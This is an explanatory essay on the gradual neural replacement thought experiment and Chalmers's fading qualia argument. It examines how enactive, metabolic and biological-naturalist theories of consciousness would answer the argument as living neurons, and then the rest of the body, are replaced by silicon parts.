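# Gradual Neural Replacement and Fading Qualia as a Challenge to Life-Based Theories of Consciousness

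## Life-based theories of consciousness and why replacement threatens them

In the thought experiment of gradual neural replacement, surgeons replace the nerve cells in a person's brain, one at a time, with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the old cells would have. At the end the brain contains nothing alive, yet the person talks, works and complains of headaches as before. Anyone who ties experience to life seems bound to say that these headaches no longer hurt, even though the person's behavior and the interactions among the brain's parts have stayed the same throughout. Zenon Pylyshyn published an early version of the scenario in 1980. The philosopher David Chalmers worked it out in detail in the 1990s under the name "fading qualia", and used it to argue that experience depends on how a brain is organized and not on what it is made of. His argument can be stated as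 five claims that cannot all be true.

The gradual replacement argument is a natural challenge to life-based theories of consciousness, which hold that a system must be alive, or made of living tissue, to have experiences. These theories belong to a wider family usually called biological naturalism. Christian de Weerd, who surveyed the family for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes it as a research programme at an early stage, whose proponents do not agree on what the name means. Much of the recent interest in it comes from the question of whether AI systems could be conscious.

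### Experience, function, metabolism and autopoiesis

Experience is what it feels like to be in a state, such as seeing the red of a tomato, tasting coffee or having a headache. Philosophers call these felt qualities qualia. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth adopts Thomas Nagel's formula that an organism is conscious if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism. Seth writes that it probably feels like something to be a bat, and probably doesn't feel like anything to be a stone. He distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, which concerns what a system can do. An ant that learns its way home across a desert arguably behaves intelligently, but that doesn't settle whether the ant feels anything on the journey.

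Functional organization is the pattern of causal dependence among a system's parts, inputs and outputs, whatever the parts are made of. For example, a thermostat turns the heating on when a room cools and off when it warms. One model uses a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes, and another uses an electronic sensor, but at that level of description they have the same functional organization. Functional organization also includes the steps that produce a system's behaviour, so someone who works out sums and someone who looks them up in a table differ in functional organization even if they give identical answers. A functional duplicate of a person would match that person's organization in enough detail to determine all of the person's behaviour, but could be made of different material. Functionalism is the view that a system's mental states, including its experiences,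 depend on its functional organization.

Metabolism is the chemical activity by which a living system uses energy and materials to maintain itself. A sleeping person still burns sugar, repairs tissue and holds body temperature steady. A charging phone also takes in energy, but it uses none of it to rebuild its own case or circuits.

Autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-production, is a related idea that the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the 1970s. The philosopher Evan Thompson (2022), in *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, breaks their definition into two conditions. The system's processes must continually regenerate the network of processes that produces them, and they must make the system a unit distinct from its surroundings. The standard example is a living cell. Chemical reactions inside the cell build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the reactions going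 by holding their ingredients together. Seth contrasts this with a car factory, which turns raw materials into cars but doesn't produce itself.

### The enactive view

The enactive approach, the oldest of the current life-based approaches, grew directly out of Maturana and Varela's biology. Thompson's *Living Ways of Sense Making* (2011) traces it to a paper of the same title that Varela gave at Stanford in 1981, an early criticism of the idea that the brain works by representing the world. Varela, Thompson and Eleanor Rosch named the approach ten years later, and Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007) is its fullest philosophical treatment.

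The reasoning starts from the fact that a cell falls apart if it stops producing itself. To last in changing surroundings, it must also register whether it is moving towards or away from breakdown and act accordingly, an ability that enactive theorists call adaptivity. They added adaptivity to Maturana and Varela's two conditions because certain artificial chemical systems, little more than membranes that catalyse their own formation, satisfy both conditions without having anything like a metabolism. Bacteria do have adaptivity. A swimming bacterium holds its course while the concentration of nutrient rises, and when the concentration falls, it tumbles at random until it finds a better direction. Nutrients are good for the bacterium and toxins are bad for it, judged by its own need to stay intact. Enactive theorists call this activity sense-making and regard it as the simplest form of cognition.

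Thompson (2011), in *Précis of Mind in Life*, holds that the organizational properties distinctive of mind are an enriched version of those fundamental to life. He is responding to the explanatory gap, the apparent impossibility of explaining why any physical process should feel like something. He argues that if we start with inert matter and pure feeling, nothing could connect them. He starts instead with the living body, which already has needs and a perspective, and asks how it becomes a body that someone feels from the inside. A gap remains, but it is now between two ways of being a body, being alive and being felt.

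A life-based theory must claim that there is no experience without life. Thompson is more guarded on this point than his slogan "Where there is life there is mind" might suggest, since the slogan says only that life is enough for mind. In his 2022 paper he discusses biopsychism, the nineteenth-century biologist Ernst Haeckel's name for the position that all organisms have feeling. He considers only whether being an organism is enough for feeling, and sets aside whether anything else, such as a robot, could also feel. He finds even the case for biopsychism incomplete, because a bacterium responds to what is good or bad for it, but it does not follow that anything feels good or bad to the bacterium. He also allows that many kinds of physical and chemical structures could realize an autopoietic organization. Arthur Reber and František Baluška, whose work he discusses, go much further and hold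 that every cell feels and nothing lifeless does.

### Godfrey-Smith on metabolism and brain dynamics

Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), also tries to use biology to narrow the explanatory gap, but gives more weight to the physical details. Metabolism takes place in water at the nanometre scale, where matter behaves in unfamiliar ways. Water molecules strike each larger molecule trillions of times a second, and everything shakes and drifts without any outside push. A cell works by biasing this "molecular storm" so that vast numbers of random movements add up to a useful result.

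Godfrey-Smith uses this picture of the cell against the old intuition that matter could not produce feeling. In 1714 Leibniz imagined walking around inside a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill. He said a visitor would find only parts pushing one another and nothing to explain a perception. Godfrey-Smith replies that the inside of a cell is nothing like a mill, and that people who find the intuition obvious have usually pictured the wrong sort of matter.

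Godfrey-Smith argues that metabolism creates a subject in a minimal sense. The bacterium *E. coli* controls its own boundary, keeps itself going, and steers by comparing the chemicals it senses now with those it sensed a few seconds earlier. It has a point of view in a richer sense than a digital camera, which also senses and computes but has no metabolism to maintain. A minimal subject need not have experiences, however. Godfrey-Smith does not dismiss biopsychism entirely, but the view he develops reserves experience for organisms with richer forms of sensing and action, and he expects that experience emerged gradually as animals evolved.

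He accepts that a computer can really perceive, learn and remember, if those abilities are described coarsely enough. But it lacks the finer activity, within and between cells, that goes with being alive, and he counts that activity as part of the functional profile that matters for experience. He therefore sees no reason to believe that such a machine could have experience relevantly like a human being's, though he doesn't claim that it would have none. On his view, anything that realized the human profile would have to include living activity, but it might not need particular chemicals such as proteins and lipids.

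By 2023 the emphasis had moved from metabolism to nervous systems. In an online talk, *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) proposed that experience depends on both the point-to-point signals that neurons send across synapses and large-scale patterns of electrical activity, such as the rhythms that an EEG picks up from the scalp. Part of his evidence comes from an experiment in which Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed fruit flies a large object and a small one that flickered at different rates. The flies usually preferred the large object, and their brain activity matched its flicker. When the experimenters activated a reward circuit to associate the small object with reward, the flies attended to it more often, and the brain's own faster rhythm synchronised with that object's flicker. Similar rhythms in other animals accompany attention, sleep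 and anaesthesia.

Godfrey-Smith connects this with the character of experience. At any moment a person's experience forms a whole, with something in the foreground, other things behind it, a sense of the body, and a mood that affects everything. This is what we would expect if experience depends on a diffuse pattern of activity that every sense can disturb, though he offers the connection as a conjecture. The view also weakens the link between consciousness and life, since a device could in principle have diffuse electrical patterns like these without metabolizing. He says in the same talk that a conscious artefact "might not have to be alive", though its hardware would have to be much more brain-like than that of present computers. His 2016 position is a life-based theory or close to one, but his 2023 position is better described as a theory about nervous systems and things physically like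 them.

### Seth's biological naturalism

Seth defines biological naturalism as the claim that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He reaches it through predictive processing, a theory of perception in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, compares the prediction with what arrives, and revises the prediction to reduce the error. The content of conscious perception is the brain's current best guess about the causes of the input.

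Seth argues that the same machinery deals with signals from inside the body, where its main job is control. When someone stands up, for example, blood pressure has to rise briefly to prevent fainting, so the body must anticipate its needs as well as record its condition. He thinks this explains why visual experiences and emotions feel different. Visual experience presents objects in space, which suits predictions for finding out what is there, while emotions feel good or bad, which suits predictions for keeping the body within the limits of survival. A formless background feeling of being alive may underlie both.

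Seth then extends this account of regulation from organs to single neurons, each of which must maintain its own chemistry or die. To connect these levels, he uses the free energy principle, a mathematical account of systems that persist. An organism could in principle calculate the key quantity, variational free energy, from its own sensory signals. Free energy is never smaller than the signals' surprisal, a measure of how improbable they are given the organism's implicit model of the world. Over the long run, average surprisal equals entropy, which measures how spread out the organism's states are. An organism that keeps free energy low therefore tends to stay within the narrow range of states in which it can live. Under some simplifying assumptions, free energy reduces to prediction error, which leads Seth to treat the activity by which a cell maintains itself and the activity behind conscious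 perception as, in some physical sense, the same. He notes that the principle's larger claims are still disputed.

If that is right, no level of the brain is merely hardware that the mind runs on. Seth writes that what an autopoietic system is cannot be separated from what it does. A conscious AI would therefore have to be alive.

He rejects carbon chauvinism, the idea that only carbon-based life could be conscious, and leaves open what else might count as living. He also rejects biopsychism, but does not try to say what separates conscious organisms from the others. He grants that his case may be wrong in its details or altogether. He is more confident that his view is no more speculative than its computational rivals, since every known conscious system is alive.

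### Views that require biology but not life

Some biological naturalists hold that consciousness requires a particular biological property, but not life itself. De Weerd distinguishes this thesis from the thesis that a conscious system must be alive, and points out that an artificial system with many of the proposed properties, including metabolism and autopoiesis, would not straightforwardly have to be alive. Anyone who holds that life is necessary must therefore also explain how their favoured property relates to being alive.

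John Searle coined the term "biological naturalism" for the view that conscious states are higher-level properties of lower-level neurobiological states but do not reduce to them. He argued for many years that a computer running the right program only simulates thinking. His formulation ties consciousness to neurobiology and does not require an organism to feed, heal or maintain itself.

Ned Block has briefly and tentatively suggested that consciousness may depend on the way nervous systems alternate continually between electrical and chemical signalling. An electrical pulse travels along a neuron and releases a chemical at the synapse, and the chemical changes the electrical state of the next cell. A manufactured device could presumably alternate in the same way without being alive. Bradford Saad's *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* (2024) lists Block among writers who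 favour biological accounts of experience but occasionally concede that non-biological systems might have it. Neither Searle nor Block holds a life-based theory, but the replacement argument also bears on their views, because an ordinary silicon chip has neither neurobiology nor chemical synapses.

### Unable to do it, or able to do it without feeling

Saad covers all these positions with one thesis, the biological requirement: a system must have some biological state to have an experience. This "must" refers to natural law, so someone who accepts the requirement can grant that robots could be conscious in a universe with different laws, and deny only that the actual laws permit conscious robots.

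The requirement is weaker than the older doctrines. Biological reductionists identify each experience with a biological state, for example pain with a pattern of neural firing. Other theorists keep experiences and biological states distinct but hold that, given the laws of nature, some biological state is always enough to produce the experience. Saad's thesis implies neither claim, and a dualist about mind and body can accept it as readily as a materialist. It also follows from what he calls hybrid views, on which an experience depends partly on biology and partly on something else. One example is the theory that information becomes conscious when a central "workspace" broadcasts it through the brain, provided that neurons do the broadcasting.

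The "tethering" view also satisfies the biological requirement. It holds that experience depends on functional organization alone, but that only a living brain can produce the organization in question. Its proponents agree with Chalmers that a silicon duplicate of a conscious brain would be conscious, but deny that such a duplicate is physically possible. Searle, who also accepts the biological requirement, would deny that the silicon brain was conscious, however well it worked, because it would lack the neurobiology. He and the tethering theorist disagree about nearly everything that the replacement scenario brings up.

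Eric Schwitzgebel's *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* divides biological naturalism into two kinds of view along much the same line. On the first, computers of familiar design cannot reach some level of ability that consciousness requires, because reaching it takes something like a metabolism or the right sort of self-organization. Schwitzgebel means "broad-brush" abilities, visible from outside or in the general plan of the mind, such as long-term memory, a grammar that recombines words, and the capacity to pick out the edges of objects. On the second, a machine might match a person, a dog or a frog in all such respects and still feel nothing, because consciousness also requires fine-grained processes that the machine lacks. Schwitzgebel suggests reading Godfrey-Smith as an example of the first view, Searle as an example of the second, and Block as exploring both,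 but warns that the texts are often ambiguous.

How to classify Godfrey-Smith's view depends on the level of detail. He accepts that machines can have many broad abilities but thinks they differ from living systems at a finer level, so his 2016 paper could fit either of Schwitzgebel's groups as worded. The replacement scenario, however, fixes the brain's organization in enough detail to determine everything the person would ever do, and Godfrey-Smith clearly holds that lifeless parts will not do the same things at that level. Seth is harder to place. He distinguishes a weak biological naturalism, on which only living systems can implement the functional organization that consciousness needs, from a strong one, on which consciousness depends on the living material itself. He leans towards the strong version but adds that the relevant properties of living material might turn out to be functional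 ones at a finer grain.

The replacement argument directly challenges only the claim that a lifeless system could do everything a conscious animal does and have no experience. The scenario assumes that each silicon part does everything the neuron it replaces did. Those who think nothing lifeless could do this reject the assumption, and they need to explain what the silicon part would get wrong. Anyone who accepts the assumption but still holds that the finished silicon brain feels nothing has to explain what happened to experiences such as headaches as the neurons were replaced.

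## The replacement argument, premise by premise

### The scenario before Chalmers

The replacement scenario began in a dispute about meaning. In 1980 Searle published his Chinese room argument, in which someone who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. The answers pass for a native speaker's, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, which also requires the "causal powers" of a brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* lists the main replies. One of them, the brain simulator reply, supposes that the program copies every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle answered that a person could reproduce the same pattern with water pipes and valves, and that the pipes would obviously understand nothing.

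Pylyshyn's commentary appeared in the same journal issue as Searle's paper. He took Searle to be saying that two systems could function identically but have different causal powers because they were made of different materials. If so, he wrote, a person whose brain cells were gradually replaced by circuit chips with the same inputs and outputs would keep speaking as before, but would "eventually stop meaning anything by it". Pylyshyn thought this consequence astonishing and counted it against Searle. He also challenged Searle to say at which level the material matters, whether whole neurons, protein molecules or atoms, since someone could simulate any of these in a different material. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett reprinted Searle's paper in their anthology *The Mind's I* (1981). In their commentary, which a blog reposted as *Minds, Brains and Programs* (2007), they complained that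 Searle gives no clear way to tell when the meaning has gone.

John Haugeland, writing in the same issue as Pylyshyn, imagined a Chinese speaker whose neurons can no longer trigger one another. A tiny, very fast demon in her brain stimulates each neuron exactly when its neighbours would have. Haugeland thought she would still understand Chinese, even though her neurons had lost the right causal powers and the demon now supplying those powers knew only English. Searle agreed that she would understand, but replied that her neurons still had the right powers and only needed the demon's help. A life-based theorist can say much the same, because the woman's neurons remain alive and the demon only carries signals between them. Pylyshyn's case is harder for such a theorist because his chips replace the cells.

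Steven Savitt returned to Haugeland's demon in a 1982 commentary on the brain simulator reply. Tom Cuda (1985) used a replacement scenario to attack "neural chauvinism", the view that only neurons could support a mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the scenario with the Chinese room through the case of Otto, who has a disease that disables his neurons one after another. Surgeons replace them with artificial neurons that Searle operates by radio from inside the room. If Searle makes each artificial neuron do what the healthy one did, nobody else will notice a difference, but it remains an open question whether Otto will.

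Searle considered several outcomes of silicon replacement in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). In one, the patient's experience shrinks to nothing, and as it shrinks they hear their own voice carrying on as normal but cannot control it. In another, the patient becomes paralysed. Searle used these cases to argue that consciousness and outward behaviour can each exist without the other.

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, calls the replacement scenario "relatively familiar" and cites Pylyshyn, Savitt, Cuda and Searle. He gave a second version in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). He added a strict account of what stays the same throughout, and argued that every description of what happens to experience along the way is implausible unless experience stays the same too.

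### What the replacement preserves

Chalmers defines a functional organization by the number of components, the possible states of each, and a set of rules. The rules determine how each component's next state depends on the previous states of all the components and on outside inputs, and how the system's outputs depend on those states.

A network of three units, A, B and C, shows how this works. Each unit is on or off, the input is a button, and the output is a buzzer. A is on if someone was pressing the button a moment earlier. B is on if A was on a moment earlier. C is on if both A and B were on a moment earlier, and the buzzer sounds whenever C is on. If someone holds the button down for two moments and then lets go, the network runs as follows.

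| Moment | Button | A | B | C and buzzer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | pressed | off | off | off |
| 1 | pressed | on | off | off |
| 2 | released | on | on | off |
| 3 | released | off | on | on |
| 4 | released | off | off | off |

After a press lasting only one moment, A and B are never on together, so the buzzer stays silent. The three units have eight possible combinations of states and the button has two positions, so a list of sixteen cases covers all the rules. Three neurons, three transistors or three people with flags could follow them. If an engineer replaces B with a chip that follows B's rule, the organization stays the same. If the chip reacts one moment too late, the buzzer doesn't sound until someone has held the button for three moments, so the organization has changed.

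A brain has functional organization at many levels of detail. Describing it as a system of two components, the hemispheres, would leave out nearly everything about how the person behaves. Functional duplicates must match in enough detail to determine even how the person would answer questions that nobody ever asks, and Chalmers thinks the level of individual neurons is probably fine enough. They must also be in corresponding states when compared, since otherwise a sleeping twin would count as sharing the organization of someone awake.

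According to Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance, if a system has conscious experiences, then any system with the same functional organization, at a fine enough level of detail, has qualitatively identical experiences. A silicon duplicate of someone with a headache would therefore have a headache that feels the same.

### Building the series

Chalmers's series starts with a person at a noisy basketball game who sees bright red and yellow uniforms, smells junk food and has a throbbing headache. It ends with Robot, a functional duplicate of that person made of silicon. Chalmers assumes that Robot experiences nothing, in order to refute that assumption.

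In the first intermediate case, a silicon chip replaces one neuron. Tiny transducers on the chip convert the electrical signals and chemical ions that would have reached the neuron into a digital signal. The chip computes what the neuron would have done, and other transducers convert the result into electrical and chemical outputs. The surrounding neurons receive exactly what they would have received from the original neuron.

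In the second case, a chip also replaces a neighbouring neuron. The two chips no longer need to communicate chemically, so Chalmers replaces the converters between them with an ordinary digital connection. As chips replace more neighbours in the same way, the silicon region grows. Inside it, no cells metabolize and no chemicals cross synapses. Living chemistry plays a part only at the region's edge, where chips still exchange signals with neurons. In the last case, no neurons remain. Chalmers estimates that a brain has about a hundred billion neurons, so replacing them one at a time takes about that many steps. If other brain cells, such as the glial cells that surround neurons, contribute to the brain's organization, he replaces them as well.

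The size of the steps is not essential. Mogensen (2025) points out in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that one could replace parts of neurons, or larger groups of cells, provided that the person's behavioural capacities stayed the same. The series also does not have to follow one person over time. Speaks (2018), in *Fading qualia and dancing qualia*, asks what it is like to be the thing undergoing the replacement, but Chalmers describes a range of possible systems, each slightly different from the one before, so his argument does not depend on whether the person at the start survives to the end.

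Throughout the series, the brain or its replacement stays connected to a body. Defenders of theories that tie experience to the life of the whole organism could therefore say that a silicon brain inside a living body is still part of a living system. To test those theories, the series has to continue until the heart, gut and skin are artificial too.

### Five claims that cannot all be true

Applied to life-based theories, the argument comes down to a conflict among five claims:

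1. A system with no living tissue has no experience.
2. The laws of nature permit a series of systems that leads, by small steps that preserve functional organization, from a living person with vivid experiences to a system with no living tissue.
3. Experience does not disappear suddenly between one member of the series and the next.
4. Experience does not fade unnoticed in a rational subject.
5. If experience disappears along the series, it does so either suddenly or by fading.

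In a series of the kind that claim 2 allows, the first member has vivid experiences and, by claim 1, the last has none, so experience disappears somewhere in between. By claim 5, it disappears either suddenly or by fading. Claim 3 rules out sudden disappearance, so it must fade. Chalmers uses the name Joe for a subject about halfway along, whose experience is faint but not gone. Joe has the same functional organization as the person at the start, so he reasons just as well and describes the uniforms as bright and the headache as throbbing. He has not noticed that his experience has faded, which claim 4 rules out. At least one of the five claims is therefore false.

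The contradiction follows only if claims 1, 3, 4 and 5 are true as a matter of natural law. Claim 2 concerns what those laws permit, and nobody has built such a series. If claim 3 meant only that no one's experience has ever vanished in this way, we could not infer from it what would happen in a series that someone might build.

Chalmers would give up claim 1. Anyone who wants to keep it has to reject one of the others, and each rejection leads to a different reply:

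- *No lifeless part could do the work.* Someone who denies claim 2 thinks that the laws of nature rule out the series, because at some point a silicon part would fail to do what living tissue did. Godfrey-Smith's 2016 view and the tethering view both lead here.
- *Experience vanishes at once.* Someone who denies claim 3 accepts that replacing a single neuron could take a person from vivid experience to none.
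- *Experience fades unnoticed.* Someone who denies claim 4 accepts that Joe could be rational and still be badly mistaken about how faint his experience has become.
- *It becomes indeterminate whether any experience remains.* Someone who denies claim 5 thinks that there are members of the series of which it is neither true nor false that they have experiences, much as there are borderline heaps of sand. Mogensen defends a reply of this kind.

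The first reply, unlike the others, leaves Chalmers's own conclusion standing. Speaks condenses Chalmers's argument into two premises: if functional duplicates without experience are possible under the actual laws, then so is unnoticed fading; and unnoticed fading is not possible. It follows that such duplicates are not possible either. But organizational invariance is only a conditional principle, as Mogensen notes, and is compatible with the view that every functional duplicate of a human brain would have to consist of neurons and similar cells. A defender of claim 1 can therefore accept everything Chalmers tries to prove, as long as they can show that claim 2 is false.

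Chalmers rejects purely practical objections. People already have artificial arms and legs, and he sees no reason in principle why an artificial neuron could not exist. Even if a chip turned out to be too large to fit where the neuron was, gradual replacement would surely still be possible between some pairs of systems, and he thinks it would be arbitrary to say that organizational invariance holds only for those pairs. Showing that the surgery is hopelessly difficult is therefore not enough to refute claim 2.

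### Natural law and plausibility

Chalmers claims that the laws of nature rule out a functional duplicate without experience, though he grants that one is conceivable and may be logically possible. He points out that a world in which relativity is false is also conceivable, but that this is no evidence against Einstein. Life-based theorists therefore can't support their view by observing that a silicon brain that feels nothing is easy to imagine. Saad's biological requirement is also a claim about natural law, so it conflicts with organizational invariance if lifeless functional duplicates are possible.

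This restriction also limits what Chalmers can conclude. He starts from the fact that human brains produce experience, which we know from our own case and cannot derive from logic. So even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that experience is nothing more than functional organization. Chalmers calls his position nonreductive functionalism, the view that, given the laws of nature, experience always accompanies the right organization. Both physicalists and dualists can accept this view because it leaves open whether experience is physical.

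The fading argument also supports only part of the principle of organizational invariance. If it works, Joe and Robot have experiences, but Robot might still see blue where the person at the start saw red. To exclude that possibility, Chalmers adds a second argument, in which someone switches a person back and forth between a neural circuit and a silicon one. He originally thought the second argument was stronger, but Mogensen reports that Chalmers has since changed his mind. A life-based theory implies that lifeless systems have no experience at all, so the fading argument would be enough to refute it.

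Chalmers does not regard either argument as a proof. He says proofs are rarely available in this area, since nobody can even disprove the hypothesis that only one being in the world is conscious. He calls his thought experiments a "plausibility argument" and compares them with Schrödinger's cat, the imagined cat that is apparently both alive and dead until someone looks. Schrödinger's example does not settle which interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, but it shows what is odd about each of them, and every interpretation has to account for it. Similarly, someone can still deny that Robot has experiences, but they have to accept more implausible consequences than they might have expected.

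This should worry a life-based theorist more if the independent case for claim 1 is weak. Someone who accepts claim 1 only because silicon seems the wrong sort of stuff has little reason to keep it, given how odd Joe's situation would be. With strong scientific evidence that experience depends on metabolism, a theorist could reasonably keep claim 1 and accept sudden loss or unnoticed fading.

### Other materials and networks of people

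The argument does not depend on silicon. Chalmers extends it to functional duplicates of any material, size or shape by constructing a new series of cases between the original person and the duplicate. If each step preserves functional organization, the same questions arise about the intermediate cases, and he draws the same conclusion. He accepts that a suitably organized system of water pipes would have experiences.

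Chalmers also extends the argument to networks of people. Block had objected to functionalism that the population of China could in principle reproduce the organization of a brain, and that it would be bizarre to suppose that this created a group mind. Chalmers replies that it seems just as strange that a mass of neurons should create a mind, and yet it does. He then imagines tiny people replacing the neurons one by one. They could instead be people of normal size outside the body, who send and receive the signals by radio. Each person can then take over the tasks of others, keeping written records of the state of each component, until one person is doing everything. The result is something like Searle's Chinese room. Chalmers concludes that this system too would have experiences, even though most of its organization now consists of marks on paper. The experiences would not belong to the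 person doing the paperwork, who only keeps the process going.

Hofstadter and Dennett help explain why the end of this series is much harder to accept than the beginning. In *Minds, Brains and Programs* they describe thought experiments about artificial minds as settings of five knobs, which control the material, the level of detail, the physical size, the kind of demon that does the work, and the speed. Searle's room is large and slow, and the worker inside is a human, with whom readers naturally identify. Hofstadter and Dennett think these settings account for much of the room's appeal as an argument against machine understanding. Chalmers's silicon series changes the material but keeps the other settings close to those of a living brain, so it gives readers fewer such distractions.

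Some philosophers regard the extension as a reason to doubt the argument. Mogensen, for instance, asks whether it is plausible that a large group of people with walkie-talkies would be conscious if they were organized in the right way. If the reasoning about silicon applies equally well to the group, someone who is sure that the group feels nothing can conclude that the reasoning contains a mistake. They would still have to say which of the claims about fading, sudden loss and the choice between them is wrong.

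The water pipes are a clearer test of life-based theories than the people, because a network of people contains living tissue, so claim 1 does not imply that it lacks experience. Theorists who require only that a system be made of living parts might have to accept that the population of China could feel pain. Those who require the system itself to be alive can deny this, because the network, unlike each of its members, does not maintain itself as an organism does.

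## What life-based theories predict as living tissue is replaced

All life-based theories predict that the last member of the replacement series has no experience, provided that nothing in it is alive. Their predictions can differ for the members in between, because "experience requires life" does not specify what has to be alive. A neuron is alive, and so is the animal it belongs to. Replacing neurons one at a time destroys living cells from the first step, but the animal may stay alive even after its whole brain has been replaced. A theory that ties experience to living cells therefore predicts much earlier losses of experience than a theory that ties it to a living animal.

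### What has to be alive

On the cell version of the requirement, every cell that contributes to an experience must be alive, so a chip that relays signals just as the old neuron did adds nothing to what the person feels. Seth describes a proposal by the biochemist Nick Lane that would fit this version. Lane suggests that the physical basis of feeling is the voltage that a cell's metabolism maintains across its membrane. In complex animals, he gives a key role to mitochondria, the structures inside cells that release energy from food, because the fields they generate may affect how neurons fire. A chip has no mitochondria, so each replacement would remove a small part of the supposed basis of feeling.

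On the brain version, enough of the brain must be alive, but chips can help to produce experience alongside the living tissue. One of the hybrid views that Saad discusses requires neurons to broadcast information through the brain. It could take this form if its defenders let chips do some of the broadcasting.

The organism version requires the whole animal to be alive, but not each of its parts. This fits the enactive approach, which starts from a system that maintains itself as a unit. Godfrey-Smith likewise regards a multicellular animal as a new metabolic unit and therefore a new kind of subject. He leaves open what follows from cells that live on their own being minimal subjects too. Seth finds self-maintenance at every level from single neurons to whole organisms, but doesn't say at which level a replacement would have to interrupt it to impair experience.

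### From 86 billion living neurons to none

*The Cyborg Myth*, a February 2026 critique of the replacement argument by the biologist Johannes Jaeger, cites counts of around 86 billion neurons in an adult brain and more than 30 trillion cells in a human body. The table shows what each of the three versions implies as chips replace the neurons. The theorists do not state these implications, and Godfrey-Smith thinks the series of replacements is impossible. For the brain version, the table compares two thresholds, under which either a third or two-thirds of the neurons must be alive.

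| Neurons replaced | Living neurons left | Cell version | Brain version | Organism version, living body | Organism version, artificial body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86 billion | Full experience possible | Experience possible | Experience possible | Possible if a living brain counts as an organism |
| 10% | 77.4 billion | A tenth of the contribution gone | Possible | Possible | Same condition |
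| 50% | 43 billion | Half gone | Possible if a third is enough, impossible if it takes two-thirds | Possible | Same condition, harder to meet |
| 90% | 8.6 billion | Nine-tenths gone | Impossible on either threshold | Possible | Same condition, very hard to meet |
| 100% | None | Impossible | Impossible | Possible | Impossible |

The cell and brain versions make the same predictions whether the body is living or artificial, as long as the remaining neurons still receive blood and signals. "Possible" means only that the theory does not rule out experience. For example, a patient under general anaesthesia may feel nothing despite having a living brain in a living body.

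The percentages assume that surgeons spread the chips evenly among the neurons that contribute to experience, but in practice the effect would depend on where they started. The cerebellum holds roughly four-fifths of the brain's neurons, yet people with severe damage to it remain conscious. If surgeons started there, they could replace well over half of all the neurons, and the cell version would predict little or no loss. If they started with the visual areas, the red of a tomato might disappear while a headache hurt as much as ever. A defender of the brain version can't rely on a count of neurons either, and needs to say which living tissue matters.

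On a stricter reading of the cell version, an experience occurs only if all the cells that would produce it are alive. Replacing even one of the neurons that produce a headache with a chip would then end the headache. If chips replaced a tenth of the brain's neurons, spread evenly, hardly any experience would remain, because almost every experience involves a great many neurons. On the milder reading in the table, the surviving neurons still contribute, so experience would weaken gradually, which Chalmers calls fading.

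### A silicon brain in a living body

When chips have replaced every neuron, the heart still beats, the gut still digests food and the skin still heals. If that makes the person a living organism, the organism version gives no reason to think that the person has lost any experience. A defender of this version could agree with Chalmers that a silicon brain can have headaches, but add that it needs a living body to have them. The person also meets Saad's biological requirement, since digesting food is a biological state. Saad also mentions theories on which experience depends partly on features of the body. Someone who held such a theory could require those features to be biological but allow the brain to be artificial.

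A body controlled by a silicon brain might not still be a living organism, though. Christopher Tollefsen (2016), in *Brain Death and Irreplaceable Parts*, argues that the brain is an irreplaceable part, and that whatever remains after its loss is not the organism that existed before. What remains could still be alive, however, so his conclusion doesn't settle the question for a life-based theory. The philosopher Eric Olson once held that a human life requires a working brainstem, the lowest part of the brain, which controls breathing. In *The Role of the Brainstem in Personal Identity*, he concedes that the neurologist Alan Shewmon appears to have refuted this. Shewmon has documented patients whose bodies kept functioning on ventilators long after doctors had diagnosed brain death. If those bodies were living organisms, a body controlled by a silicon brain would presumably be one too.

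Even if the body is alive, the silicon brain may not be part of it. Alexander Pruss (2007), in *Animalism and Brains*, defines a prosthesis as a mechanical device that does the work of a body part but that the body neither maintains nor nourishes. He argues that a prosthesis is never part of the animal that uses it. Contact lenses do some of the work of the eye's own lenses, but nobody counts them as parts of the body. If a roomful of machinery replaced a patient's heart, the patient would not have grown to fill the room. If a motor broke down and a doctor turned the shaft by hand, she would not become part of the patient. Pruss holds that an artificial heart small enough to fit inside the chest is not part of the patient either, because size can't matter.

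By this reasoning, silicon neurons with their own power supply would not be parts of the organism. Once every neuron had been replaced, a machine inside the skull would control a living body. A defender of the organism version must then say whether the processes that produce experience have to take place in the organism. If they do, each chip moves a little of the brain's work outside the organism, and this version predicts much the same losses as the cell or brain version. If they don't, a computer in another building that controlled a living body by radio would also meet the requirement, and few people who tie experience to life would be happy with that result.

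The replacement argument can avoid these difficulties by extending replacement to the rest of the body. Jaeger notes that Hans Moravec did this in 1988, when he imagined artificial devices replacing every cell until only a robot replica remained. The body has about 350 times as many cells as the brain has neurons, but surgeons could replace a whole organ at a time as long as the person's behaviour stayed the same. For example, an artificial stomach would still have to send the signals that make the person ask for dinner. Nothing in the final robot is alive, so all three versions imply that it has no experience.

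If the person with a silicon brain and a living body still had vivid experiences, the organism version implies that these disappear at some point as the liver, skin and other organs are replaced, even though nothing in the brain changes. Its defender must again choose between fading and sudden loss, and must also accept the odd result that a headache depends on the patient's having a living liver or skin.

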